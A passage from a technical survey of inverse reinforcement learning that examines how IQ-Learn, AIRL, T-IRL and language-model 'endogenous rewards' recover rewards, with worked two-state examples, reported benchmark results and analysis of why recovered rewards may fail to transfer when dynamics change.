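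Garg and colleagues also offer a variant whose learned reward depends only on the state. It averages over the learner's actions instead of the expert's, so it can learn from recordings that contain no actions. In the two-state world, the only state-based reward that fits the expert is the true reward plus a constant. In a simulated maze, the recovered reward was high on every side of the target, whichever way the agent was moving. With little data, the variant imitates less well than ordinary IQ-Learn. Its return on Hopper from one demonstration was 2,507, against 3,546 for ordinary IQ-Learn, and it needed ten demonstrations to reach 3,465. The restriction helps only if the true reward doesn't depend on actions, which may not be clear from the recordings alone.

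### Squaring a single next state

With random transitions, the squared penalty is too large by the variance of γV(s′), as noted in the previous section. Kang adds that more data doesn't remove this excess, because it is part of the loss. A recording contains only one next state for each step. With two independent next states for the same state and action, one could multiply the two readings instead of squaring one, and the randomness would average out.

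The excess depends on V, so it also affects which reward the penalty selects. It is zero for the log-probability reward, whose soft value is the same in every state, and it pulls the selection toward that reward. Suppose each move in the two-state world ends in the wrong state one time in five. The true reward makes R's soft value exceed L's by 1. A very weak penalty, computed exactly, selects a reward that shrinks this gap to 0.081, and squaring single readings shrinks it further to 0.071. The extra distortion is small here because the penalty had already removed most of the gap. It could matter more where some actions have much less certain outcomes than others.

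Kang's lecture note ends with a 2025 framework by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and others for correcting this bias. A second function learns to predict V(s′) from the state and action. Its squared error estimates the variance, which the method subtracts from the main loss. Because the second function is trained to minimize the error being subtracted, training becomes a minimax problem. This brings back some of the structure that IQ-Learn was designed to avoid.

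### Fixing the reward of one action

Removing the sampling bias leaves V undetermined, but the economists' assumption from the first section determines it by fixing the reward of one action, the anchor action, in each state. Kang presents Magnac and Thesmar's proof that the whole reward is then unique if the policy, dynamics and discount are known.

Let b be the anchor action, with a reward of zero. The soft Bellman equation gives Q(s, b) = γE[V(s′)], and the softmax rule gives Q(s, b) = V(s) + log π(b|s). Setting the two equal yields

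V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − log π(b|s)

Only V is unknown here. The equation has exactly one solution, and repeated substitution converges to it. The action probabilities then give the other Q-values, and the read-back formula gives the rewards.

In the two-state world, with "stay" as the anchor, the equation in L is V(L) = 0.5V(L) + 0.974, so V(L) = 1.948. In R it is V(R) = 0.5V(R) + 0.474, so V(R) = 0.948. Switching out of L has a Q-value of 1.948 − 0.474 = 1.474, and subtracting half of V(R) leaves a reward of 1. The same steps give −1 for switching out of R, as in the first section's table.

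These numbers are wrong for this expert, because the true reward for staying in R is 1. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it doesn't restrict which behaviour the model can fit, which also means that no recording of this expert can show that the assumption is false. Economists studying bus-engine replacement have outside evidence, the price of a new engine. A researcher training a model to imitate human drivers would need a manoeuvre whose reward is known in every traffic situation, and it is hard to think of one. The anchor must also appear often enough in the data, because an error in estimating a small probability becomes a large error in its logarithm and spreads through V to other states.

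### What the correlation of 0.99 measured

Garg and colleagues present their recovered rewards as a reason to use IQ-Learn for inverse reinforcement learning. Their best-known result is a Pearson correlation of 0.99 between the recovered and true rewards on Hopper. The other correlations were 0.99 on the pole-balancing task, 0.92 on the lunar-landing game, 0.86 on HalfCheetah and 0.67 on the Atari game Pong.

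According to the appendix, the Hopper figure compares total rewards over whole episodes after training on ten expert demonstrations. The appendix doesn't specify which policies produced the episodes. Matching totals is a much easier test than matching single steps because potential shaping almost disappears from a total. In a discounted sum, the shaping terms cancel as the soft values did in IQ-Learn's derivation, leaving only Φ at the starting state. If transitions are deterministic and all episodes start in the same state, the totals for every reward in the expert's family, even the log-probability of the expert's actions, have a correlation of exactly 1 with the true totals. This holds only approximately for Hopper, because its episodes end when the robot falls and the totals may not have been discounted.

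Episode length can also raise the correlation. A robot that stays upright longer collects a larger total under almost any reward that is usually positive. In the same comparison on Hopper, the correlation was 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL, even though an ideal GAIL discriminator becomes nearly constant. The 0.86 on HalfCheetah may be better evidence, because HalfCheetah episodes almost always have the same length.

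Garg and colleagues also compared IQ-Learn with classical maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in a small grid world. The two methods' rewards looked very similar, and IQ-Learn took less than a third of the time to compute them. This similarity supports the derivation, but it can't show that either method found the true reward, because both face the same ambiguity.

A high correlation on visited states also doesn't show whether the reward is correct elsewhere. Suppose a more careful expert in the two-state world always heads for R, so the recordings never include staying in L. A reward that is correct everywhere else but gives 10 for staying in L would have a correlation of 1 with the true reward across the recorded steps. A new learner trained on it would go to L and stay there.

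### A stricter comparison

Step-by-step correlation has the opposite fault. It gives low scores to rewards that differ from the true one only by harmless shaping. On the expert's steps, the reward that IQ-Learn's vanishing penalty selects has a correlation of only 0.44 with the true reward, although both produce exactly the same policy.

The EPIC distance, short for equivalent-policy invariant comparison, removes shaping before it compares two rewards. Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed it in 2020. It replaces each reward with a standard form,

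C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)]

where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. Adding any potential shaping to r leaves C unchanged. If c is the correlation between two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, the distance is √((1 − c)/2). It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive scale, and 1 for opposite rewards.

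With uniform distributions in the two-state world, the standard form of the true reward is 0.25 for a step that ends in R and −0.25 for a step that ends in L. The standard form of IQ-Learn's reward is 0.25 for an action that normally leads to R and −0.25 for the other action. The two forms are equal on every transition that can occur, so the distance over those transitions is 0. They differ on transitions that the dynamics rule out, such as "stay" in L ending in R. Over all eight combinations of state, action and next state, including these, their correlation is 0 and the distance is 0.707.

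The distance depends on the set of transitions because the true reward scores where the agent is, while the read-back reward scores which action it took. The second version of the comparison shows that the read-back reward encodes the old dynamics. A better choice of V wouldn't reduce the distance, because every read-back reward is the log-policy plus shaping by V, and EPIC removes the shaping. All Q-functions that produce the same policy therefore have the same EPIC distance from the true reward. Garg and colleagues' correlations use the raw rewards, as do those in the larger 2026 comparison.

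### The loop-free method's experiments

Chen and colleagues address the ambiguity in V. Their method learns a Q-function from a diffusion model of the expert's actions, but it can learn only how Q changes between actions in the same state. They prove that this leaves an unknown offset for each state, which is the same freedom as Φ. They train a separate network to set the offsets by minimizing the squared read-back rewards along recorded transitions, plus a small penalty on the offsets.

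This resembles the selection rule in IQ-Learn, except that the transitions come from a reference policy as well as from the expert. The method also requires Q to be zero in terminal states, assuming that the agent collects no reward after the task ends. This adds some outside information, but only about the end of an episode. Removing the offsets lowered performance on all the tasks tested.

The six tasks were the three mazes, the kitchen, pushing a T-shaped block into place, and turning a pen with a robot hand. Chen and colleagues compared each recovered reward with the true one on the same state-action samples. The table gives averages over the six tasks. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relationship between the two rewards is to a straight line, and Spearman's compares only their rankings.

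| Method | Approach | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free method | Separate stages, offline | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| ML-IRL | Maximum likelihood | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| DIFO | Adversarial, diffusion-based | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| AIRL | Adversarial | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| ValueDICE | Q-function with adversarial policy | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| DRAIL | Adversarial, diffusion-based | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| CLARE | Offline inverse reinforcement learning | 0.54 | 0.66 |
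| IQ-Learn | Inverse soft-Q learning | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Offline ML-IRL | Maximum likelihood, offline | 0.47 | 0.54 |

The loop-free method had the highest Pearson and Spearman correlations on five of the six tasks each. IQ-Learn's Pearson correlations ranged from 0.34 in the kitchen to 0.65 in the largest maze, far below the 0.99 reported for Hopper. The tasks differ, and unlike the Hopper figure, these correlations are computed over single state-action pairs. They also count shaping as error. The 0.44 in the two-state world came from a flawless solution, so a score of 0.53 doesn't by itself show that IQ-Learn failed to find a reward that explains the expert. Its penalty may have selected a version of the reward unlike the one the environment's designers wrote.

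Retraining is a more direct test. For the mazes and the kitchen, Chen and colleagues trained new policies on the recovered rewards with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and ran them in the original environments. They report that the loop-free method came first or close to first in most comparisons. With the method's default settings, the new policy succeeded in 98% of attempts in the smallest maze, 39% in the medium one and 31% in the largest. The Pearson correlations for the same mazes were 0.83, 0.76 and 0.84, so the reward with the highest correlation led to the lowest success rate. Larger mazes are harder to learn under any reward, which may explain much of the drop, but the correlations did not predict it.

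The results also depend on a margin that doesn't come from the demonstrations. To anchor the Q-function, the method requires the expert's recorded action to score a fixed margin above slightly altered versions of that action. Halving the margin cut the success rate in the smallest maze from 98% to 57%, and doubling it cut the rate to 61%.

The choice of reference policy matters too. Like the prior in coherent imitation, it represents how the expert would act without any reward, and the method attributes only departures from it to the reward. Chen and colleagues tested two reference policies on simulated robots: a uniform distribution and a fixed bell-shaped distribution for each state. The uniform policy led to a higher return on Swimmer (285 against 208), and the bell-shaped one did better on Hopper (3,868 against 3,414). Chen and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations alone can't separate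 an unknown reference policy from the reward without further assumptions.

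## Re-using the recovered signal when the environment changes

If a robot loses the use of a leg after learning to walk, or a warehouse moves its shelves, the old policy no longer fits. People hope to keep the recovered reward and train a new policy on it. But rewards that explain the expert equally well in the original environment can lead to very different behaviour in the new one.

### One state with its actions swapped

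In the first section, we swapped the two actions in both states of the two-state world. Swapping them only in L makes the cause easier to see. "Stay" now moves the agent from L to R, "switch" leaves it in L, and both actions in R work as before. We freeze several reward tables from the original world and train a new learner on each in the altered world, with the same discount and entropy weight. The last column gives the learner's discounted true reward, averaged over the two starting states.

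| Frozen reward | Goes from L to R | Stays in R | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.622 | 0.622 | 1.122 |
| Smallest-norm reward from inverse soft-Q learning | 0.426 | 0.625 | 1.028 |
| Log-probability of the expert's action | 0.378 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| "Stay" pays 0 by decree | 0.162 | 0.588 | 0.841 |
| Constant, from an ideal GAIL discriminator | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

In the original world, the first four tables all reproduced the expert exactly. Each of them equals the true reward plus potential shaping, Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)], where the expectation uses the old transitions. In the altered world, harmless shaping would have to use the new transitions. A frozen table therefore amounts to the true reward, plus harmless shaping, plus an error:

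γ ( E_new[Φ(s′)] − E_old[Φ(s′)] )

The error is zero for both actions in R, because they still lead where they used to. In L, "stay" used to end in L and now ends in R, so its error is 0.5 × (Φ(R) − Φ(L)). For the smallest-norm reward, Φ is −0.72 in L and −1.53 in R, so moving to R carries a false penalty of 0.40 and remaining in L carries a false bonus of the same size. The penalty and bonus are 0.5 for the log-probability reward and 1 for the table that fixes the reward for "stay" at 0, which explains the order of the rows. That last table does worse than choosing actions at random because it gives a reward of 1 for "switch" in L, which used to lead to R but now keeps the learner in L.

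Retraining with the log-probability reward gives the same result as copying the old policy into the changed environment, because the new learner repeats the expert's old action probabilities under any dynamics. It still chooses "switch" in L with probability 0.622, and therefore reaches R with probability 0.378.

IQ-Learn's formula for reading a reward from a Q-function, Q(s, a) − γV(s′), also causes a problem if a user applies it during retraining and takes each next state from the new environment. Even the exact Q-function for the true reward then gives 0.974 − 0.5 × 2.948 = −0.5 for "stay" in L and 0.5 for "switch". The formula equals the log-probability reward plus shaping by V. This shaping does not change the learned policy when s′ is the state that actually follows, so the learner reaches R with probability 0.378 whatever V is. To do better, the user has to compute the rewards with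 the old transitions and save them before the change.

Garg and colleagues say that IQ-Learn's recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which prevents any simple use of them for transfer. They suggest, as future work, fitting a separate reward model to the trained Q-function. That would at least hold the rewards at their values under the old transitions, but the smallest-norm row shows that a saved reward table can still contain the old dynamics.

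### How AIRL splits its discriminator

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method, AIRL, for recovering a reward that survives such changes. It keeps GAIL's alternation between a classifier and a policy, but gives the classifier a fixed form:

D = exp(f) / ( exp(f) + π(a|s) )

Here π(a|s) is the learner's own probability of the action. The program fills in this value, so training the classifier adjusts only f. The learner's reward is the log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). Averaged over actions, the −log π(a|s) term is the entropy bonus, so the learner performs maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with f as the reward.

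When the learner matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL. But in AIRL, D is 0.5 only if exp(f) equals π(a|s), so f must equal the logarithm of the expert's policy. The information about the expert stays in f because the learner's policy is a separate term in the formula for D.

By itself this only yields the log-probability reward, which failed in the altered world. AIRL therefore splits f into two learned functions:

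f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the candidate reward and takes only the current state as input. The terms in h have the form of potential shaping and can absorb the part of the expert's preferences that comes from planning ahead. After training, the user keeps g and discards h.

The two-state world shows how the split works. In L, the log-probabilities of "switch" and "stay" differ by 0.5. Both scores contain g(L) and h(L), so the difference comes from the next state. This means 0.5 × (h(R) − h(L)) = 0.5, so h(R) is 1 higher than h(L). For "stay", the formula gives g(L) − 0.5h(L) = −0.974 in L and g(R) − 0.5h(R) = −0.474 in R. Subtracting the first equation from the second and substituting h(R) − h(L) = 1 gives g(R) − g(L) = 1. So g is the true reward plus a constant, and h is the true soft value plus a constant. A learner trained on g in the altered world goes from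 L to R with probability 0.622.

### What the guarantee requires

Fu and colleagues prove that this outcome is general under certain conditions. If the true reward depends only on the state, and all states are "linked", then any state-only reward that explains the expert's policy equals the true reward plus a constant, whatever method returned it. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in a single step, or if a chain of such links connects them. They also prove that AIRL's g is such a reward if the dynamics are deterministic and f has reached its exact optimum. The constant is harmless in a task that never ends, but in one that can end early it creates the same bias as GAIL's reward formulas.

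The condition that the true reward depends only on the state fails if the expert cares about which action it takes. Suppose the expert in the two-state world also dislikes switching. It then prefers R over L more strongly when it is already in R. Under a state-only reward, the two actions differ only in where they lead, so the preference must be equally strong in both states. No choice of g and h fits this expert, so AIRL can return only a compromise. Letting g depend on the action makes a fit possible again, but g can then also include shaping, and may again be the logarithm of the policy.

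Linked states are needed because otherwise a state-only reward can still contain some shaping. On a grid coloured like a chessboard, where every move leads to a neighbouring square of the other colour, the agent alternates between colours whatever it does. Adding one constant to the reward of every black square and another to every white square therefore leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged. But a new robot that can stand still may settle on whichever colour received the larger constant. Fu and colleagues note that allowing the agent to remain in each state restores the links, provided that every state can be reached from every other.

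Random transitions cause a different problem. Suppose each action in the two-state world sometimes leads to the wrong state. A step from L to L scores g(L) + γh(L) − h(L), whichever action led there. For an exact match, that one number would have to equal the log-probability of "stay" after one action and of "switch" after the other, which is impossible. Fu and colleagues treat f as a noisy estimate, from a single next state, of how much better an action is than the soft value of its state. Their first theorem also fails when transitions are random, although its statement doesn't mention randomness. If every action led to L or R by the same coin toss, the states would be linked, but the expert would have no reason to prefer either action, so its behaviour would give no information about the reward.

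Practical training is more likely to miss the exact optimum than any other requirement of the proof. In their appendix, Fu and colleagues report that rewards taken from the end of training are hard to optimise from scratch, because they fit the latest policy's samples and lose the signal they gave to earlier policies. To reduce this, they trained the discriminator on the learner's samples from the previous 20 rounds. Such mixing can also leave information in a GAIL discriminator, and it means the reward they tested did not come from the equilibrium in the proof.

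Fu and colleagues overstate the converse when they claim that a reward which works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. The first section's reward of 0.5 on arrival in R depends on the next state, yet it still works after any rewiring. In their proof's counterexample, two actions lead from a start state to a good state and a bad one, and the reward has moved from those states onto the actions. When the actions' effects are swapped, the learner repeatedly visits the bad state. This shows that action-based rewards can fail when the dynamics change, but it doesn't cover every reward that depends on the next state.

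### The transfer experiments of 2017

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in a world with 16 states, four actions, randomly drawn transitions and a reward of 1 in a single state. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant. After they drew new transitions, a learner trained on that reward did as well as one trained on the true reward. A learner trained on the reward from the state-action version did only slightly better than a random policy.

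Two larger tests followed. In one, a point moved through a small maze to a goal, and the experimenters then shifted the wall so that the new learner had to go around the right side instead of the left. In the other, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled its two front legs. Scores are means over five runs in the changed environment, and higher is better. GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method whose discriminator scores whole trajectories at once.

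| What the experimenters carried over | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward, state-only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state-action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state-only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state-action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. On the ant, it produced a workable new gait. The original ant had run sideways, but this one turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs. It scored only 41% of what the true reward achieved with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. No other transferred reward or policy got the ant to move forward.

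The GAIL row gives the score of a transferred policy. Nobody froze GAIL's discriminator and trained a new ant on it, so the result does not show how a GAIL reward would have done. Fu and colleagues had ruled that test out on the grounds that the discriminator is 0.5 everywhere at the optimum. The comparison between AIRL's two versions is more informative, because policies were retrained in the same way on both rewards. In the maze, the policy retrained on the state-action reward scored −31.2, about the same as the unretrained GAIL policy's −29.9. The two-state world suggests why. If the state-action reward is close to the logarithm of the expert's policy, retraining on it mostly restores the old behaviour, which in the maze led into the wall.

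Restricting the reward to states can make imitation worse in the original environment. On HalfCheetah, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the state-action version, 1,643 for GAIL and 1,811 for the expert. On the ant, the drop was smaller, from 1,239 with the state-action version to 1,089 with the state-only one. Fu and colleagues generated all the demonstrations with policies they had trained on the true reward, so the experiments don't test what happens when a human expert cares about something outside the state.

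### State-only rewards from a Q-function

Because IQ-Learn's state-only variant averages over the learner's actions, the best reward for a fixed learner at each state-action pair now maximises

ρ_expert(s) π(a|s) (r − r²/(4α)) − ρ_π(s) π(a|s) r

where ρ(s) is the discounted frequency of visits to a state. The action probabilities cancel when we set the derivative to zero, which gives r = 2α(1 − ρ_π(s)/ρ_expert(s)). Nothing in this reward depends on the action. With a very weak penalty, the two-state world yields −0.561 in L and 0.439 in R, the true reward minus a constant. A learner trained on these saved numbers in the altered world behaves correctly.

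Even with a Q-function trained for this variant, the read-back formula still needs transitions from the original environment to recover the state-only reward. The Q-function contains the value of the states each action used to lead to, so using next states from the altered environment gives the log-probability reward again, up to shaping. The variant also needs the same conditions on the true reward and on the links between states, because Fu and colleagues' first theorem applies to state-only rewards from any method.

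Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn performs well with new starting states and unseen goals. Those tests don't show how well a recovered reward would guide a robot whose body or surroundings had changed, which AIRL's experiments measured.

### The 2024 re-examination of AIRL

Later researchers often found AIRL disappointing at both imitation and transfer. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of this to the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. Many of these researchers had replaced the original TRPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience and adds its own entropy bonus. SAC made AIRL better at imitating the expert, but the rewards transferred badly.

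Zhang and colleagues prove that a reward recovered with SAC contains an extra term, the discounted expected log-probability of the policy's next action. That term depends on the policy, and therefore on the old dynamics. They model the expert as maximising reward alone, while the learner also maximises entropy. Fu and colleagues assume an entropy bonus for both, which removes the extra term. The term therefore comes more from a mismatch between the models of expert and learner than from entropy bonuses themselves. SAC does create such a mismatch in practice, because AIRL's log-odds reward already includes an entropy bonus and SAC adds a second.

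Their remedy is to recover the reward using PPO without the extra bonus, then train the new policy on it with SAC. They tested this combination on five changes of environment. Two were the original tests, with the shifted maze wall and the disabled ant, and the other three used more complicated mazes and an ant with legs twice as long. In all five, the new policy's learning curves over five seeds were close to those of a policy trained on the true reward. Rewards recovered with SAC did poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. Six versions of the reward saved during the last million steps of training all transferred well, so the result did not depend on a lucky stopping point. On the ant, however, the reward was still changing after four million steps and needed about nine million to settle.

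These experiments suggest that several unfavourable comparisons have underrated AIRL, but they are weaker evidence about why it works. Zhang and colleagues also propose replacing the condition on linked states with the requirement that P − I have rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. This requirement can't be sufficient. Suppose both actions in L lead to R and both actions in R lead to L. P − I then has rank 1, as required for two states, but the expert chooses each action with equal probability under every state-only reward, so its behaviour reveals nothing about the reward. The older condition correctly excludes this world because its two states are not linked. The rank condition fails to exclude it because P averages over the expert's actions and so loses the differences between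 them, which are what reveal the reward.

Other work changes how training chooses the reward. Zhang and colleagues describe BC-IRL, a method from 2023, as adjusting the reward's parameters so that a policy trained on the reward matches the demonstrations better. Maximum-entropy methods instead raise the reward around the demonstrations. BC-IRL builds something like the re-optimisation test into training, but this alone does not remove the ambiguity about new dynamics, because the log-probability reward also trains a policy that matches the demonstrations perfectly. Any advantage in a changed environment would have to come from the form of the reward function or from how it generalises between states.

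### Learning from more than one environment

Recordings from a second environment can remove ambiguity about the reward that remains with only one. Suppose we have the soft expert's policy in both the original two-state world and the altered one. A candidate reward consistent with both policies can differ from the true one only by shaping that is valid under both sets of transitions. Because the actions in R are unchanged, the shaping function Φ must be the same in both worlds. "Stay" in L leads to L in the original world and to R in the altered one, so the shaping can agree only if Φ(L) = Φ(R). The reward is then determined up to a constant. Unlike AIRL's theorem, this argument also covers true rewards that depend on actions, so it would identify the reward of the expert who dislikes switching.

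Cao and colleagues proved the general version of this result for two different dynamics or discounts. Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, report that Rolland and colleagues extended it in 2022 to several experts, using an algorithm that handles only discrete states and actions. The paper also describes work by Viano and colleagues that bounds how much performance a learner loses when its dynamics differ from the expert's. The identification results require the experts to share one reward and to act optimally in each environment. Two good drivers in different cars may not meet these conditions.

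Gui and Doshi's method, T-IRL, learns a reward from what two environments have in common. If an ant has different legs disabled in each environment, its legs will move differently but its torso may move in much the same way. One neural network compresses the states from both environments into a shared description, and a separate network for each environment learns to reconstruct the original states from it. A discriminator compares the expert and the learner using only the shared description. T-IRL uses the discriminator's output to train an explicit reward function, with the same kind of update as Ni and colleagues' f-IRL. This reward function takes the ordinary state as input, so a new learner can use it without the compression network.

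They tested the reward in a third version of each task. For HalfCheetah and the ant, this version disabled different legs. In the other domain, a robot arm learned from feeding people with different disabilities and then had to scratch an itch on a person's forearm. The table gives average true rewards in the new environment. I2L is an earlier imitation method designed for learners whose dynamics differ from the expert's.

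| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Scratching an itch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 2,684 | 947 | −22.4 |
| f-IRL | 3,582 | 1,598 | −21.4 |
| I2L | 4,513 | 2,585 | −10.1 |
| T-IRL | 4,746 | 2,918 | −3.8 |
| Expert | 7,590 | 5,554 | −1.2 |

T-IRL scored highest of the four methods in every new environment. Its raw scores there were competitive with those in the source environments, as Gui and Doshi say, but the experts scored much higher in the new environments than in the sources. As a percentage of the expert's score, T-IRL fell from 79–87% in the two HalfCheetah sources to 63% in the new environment, and from 82–89% to 53% on the ant. In the scratching task, the new learner also received the task's own reward whenever it reached a terminal state, so the learned reward did not have to define success on its own.

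Gui and Doshi used SAC as the reinforcement learning algorithm, which makes the AIRL scores hard to interpret for the reason Zhang and colleagues give. AIRL had also imitated poorly before any transfer, reaching 51% and 29% of the expert's score in the two HalfCheetah source environments. AIRL and f-IRL both used state-only rewards here and received the states from the two source environments without adaptation. Their losses on the ant support Gui and Doshi's remark that a state-only reward may still depend on the dynamics. A network trained only on the leg positions of two damaged ants has to extrapolate when a third ant moves differently, even if its reward was correct for every recorded state.

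## Rewards read from language models and from other systems with a known next state

For a robot, the read-back formula Q(s, a) − γV(s′) requires measuring or modeling the transitions. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its next state is the text so far plus the token just chosen. This rule is exact and the same in every task, so the formula needs no model of the dynamics. The squared penalty in inverse soft-Q learning is also unbiased here, since each choice has only one possible next state.

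This holds only while the model generates all the text. If a user replies or a search tool returns a page, the next state includes text the model did not generate, so the transitions are uncertain again.

### Logits as Q-values

At each position, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The soft-optimal policy is also a softmax, with Q-values in place of logits. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, therefore take the logits as Q-values. With an entropy weight of 1 and no discount, the read-back formula then gives each token the reward

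r(s, a) = logit(s, a) − V(s′) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Here V(s) is the log-sum-exp of the logits at a position. Anyone with access to a model's logits can compute the resulting reward, called the endogenous reward, without further training.

The justification is that next-token training adjusts the logits to maximise the log-likelihood of the training text, and IQ-Learn without its penalty maximises the same quantity on the expert's recordings. The logits therefore solve IQ-Learn's problem if we treat the people who wrote the training text as the expert.

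But the penalty was the only part of IQ-Learn that distinguished between rewards, and likelihood training has no equivalent. Adding a constant to all the logits at one position leaves the probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. However, it raises the reward for the token chosen at that position by the constant and lowers the reward for the previous token by the same amount.

*LC-ERD* (2026), a follow-up on reasoning, overlooks this freedom. It concludes that the logits are identical to the soft Q-function because the two training problems have the same set of solutions. They do share that set, but it contains every version of the logits that such constants can produce. The training text does not determine the constants, which in a real network depend on its starting weights and architecture.

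The two-state world becomes a small language model if we write the expert's moves as letters. Each token stands for the state the agent goes to next, so R has probability 0.622 and L has probability 0.378 at every position. Logits of 0.5 for R and 0 for L produce these probabilities, and so do logits of 10.5 and 10. Suppose every response is two tokens long, V is zero after the last token, and the first position always uses the smaller pair of logits.

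| Logits at the second position | Response | First token's reward | Second token's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0 | RR | −0.474 | 0.500 | 0.026 |
| 0.5 and 0 | LR | −0.974 | 0.500 | −0.474 |
| 10.5 and 10 | RR | −10.474 | 10.500 | 0.026 |
| 10.5 and 10 | LR | −10.974 | 10.500 | −0.474 |

In the last two rows, the first token looks like a serious mistake and the second like a great success, although the model writes the same text with the same probabilities. Someone using such rewards to find the weak step in an argument could be badly misled.

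### The reward for a whole response

The totals in the table are unaffected because each V(s′) that the formula subtracts for one token comes back as V(s) for the next. Without discounting, everything between the first and last positions cancels, and the reward for a whole response is

log π(response | prompt) + V(prompt) − V(end)

The start term is the same for every response to a prompt. Li, Xu and colleagues set the Q-values after the last token to zero, so the end term is also the same for every response, and the reward ranks two responses to one prompt exactly as their likelihoods do. If a programmer instead runs the model once more after the last token and uses the resulting logits, the end term is another undetermined number that can change the ranking.

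The formula creates two practical problems. Log-probabilities are never positive, so extra tokens can't raise the total, and long responses tend to score lower than short ones. V(prompt) can also take any value, so totals for different prompts can't be meaningfully compared.

The formula also limits what further training can achieve. A new learner trained with the full entropy bonus reproduces the original model, as it does with any log-probability reward. Any improvement therefore has to come from reducing or removing the bonus, which concentrates the learner on the responses to which the original model already assigned the highest probability.

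For training without the bonus, Li, Xu and colleagues assume that the expert is a softmax agent and that the model's log-probabilities are within ε of the expert's for every possible text. They prove that, for responses of length H, the original model's return falls short of the expert's by at most an amount proportional to H²ε, and the newly trained policy's by at most an amount proportional to Hε. Because these are upper bounds, the smaller one doesn't prove that the new policy is better in any given case. The condition on ε is also very hard to meet, since no training set covers every possible text. Li, Xu and colleagues note that repeating the procedure would gain nothing, because the new policy is already optimal for its own reward.

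The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal demonstrations among the assumptions behind the endogenous reward. That assumption may be reasonable for a carefully edited set of answers, but it is much harder to accept for the web text used in pretraining, where a common error gets a higher reward than a rare correct statement.

### How well the rewards predict quality

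In earlier work, *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) applied IQ-Learn itself, including its penalty, to language models. They fine-tuned T5 and PaLM 2 models on summarisation, translation and school mathematics. The offline version of IQ-Learn modestly improved task performance and produced more varied text than likelihood training alone.

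Letting the model generate text during training further increased the variety but added little to task performance. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute the small performance gain to the model's inability to take back a token it has written. A robot that strays from the expert's path can learn to return to it, but a language model that has written a wrong word can no longer reproduce the expert's exact text.

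They then computed the rank correlation between the total reward of sampled responses and standard quality measures. For IQ-Learn, they used a version trained partly on the model's own text.

| Task | Quality measure | IQ-Learn reward | Likelihood-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Word overlap with a reference summary | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| English–German translation | Overlap with a reference translation (BLEU) | 0.43 | −0.05 |
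| School mathematics | Correct final answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Likelihood-trained logits may still be useful for judging text, despite the results in the last column. The correlations cover whole validation sets, so they mix responses to many prompts, and likelihood training leaves V(prompt) undetermined for each prompt. These arbitrary values could hide a real relationship among responses to the same prompt. IQ-Learn's penalty helps determine V(prompt), which may explain part of its advantage. Wulfmeier and colleagues did not train a new policy on any of these rewards.

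Li, Xu and colleagues tested the formula on a case it covers, comparing two responses to the same prompt. On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was higher for the better response 70.2% of the time. The best of the four trained reward models compared scored 70.1%. The best alternative without training, which prompts the same model to judge whether an answer is correct, scored 64.6%.

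Accuracy varied widely by subject. It was 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat, but 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, and guessing would give 50%. So the likelihood of a response predicted whether it sounded like a suitable reply much better than whether a calculation or program was right. The model was instruction-tuned, and such models have usually been trained on human preferences as well, so the high scores may not come from next-token prediction alone.

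The ranking also changes with the prompt. Li, Xu and colleagues tested the model on preferences from four fields, using a system prompt for each field. With the academic prompt, the model chose the response preferred by academics 76.9% of the time, but with the entertainment prompt it did so only 30.4% of the time. The reward is therefore easy to adjust, but a language model has a separate endogenous reward for each possible prompt.

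### Training new policies on the recovered rewards

Three studies froze a reward of this kind and trained a new policy on it. All three started the policy from a trained language model instead of from scratch, so none fully tests re-optimisation, but they show whether the reward can improve a model.

Li, Xu and colleagues took the reward from a frozen Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used it to train a copy of the model on mathematics problems, with a weak penalty for moving away from the original. The copy's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The largest gain was on Minerva, from 12.1 to 22.8, and the smallest was on AIME 2024, from 19.0 to 20.4.

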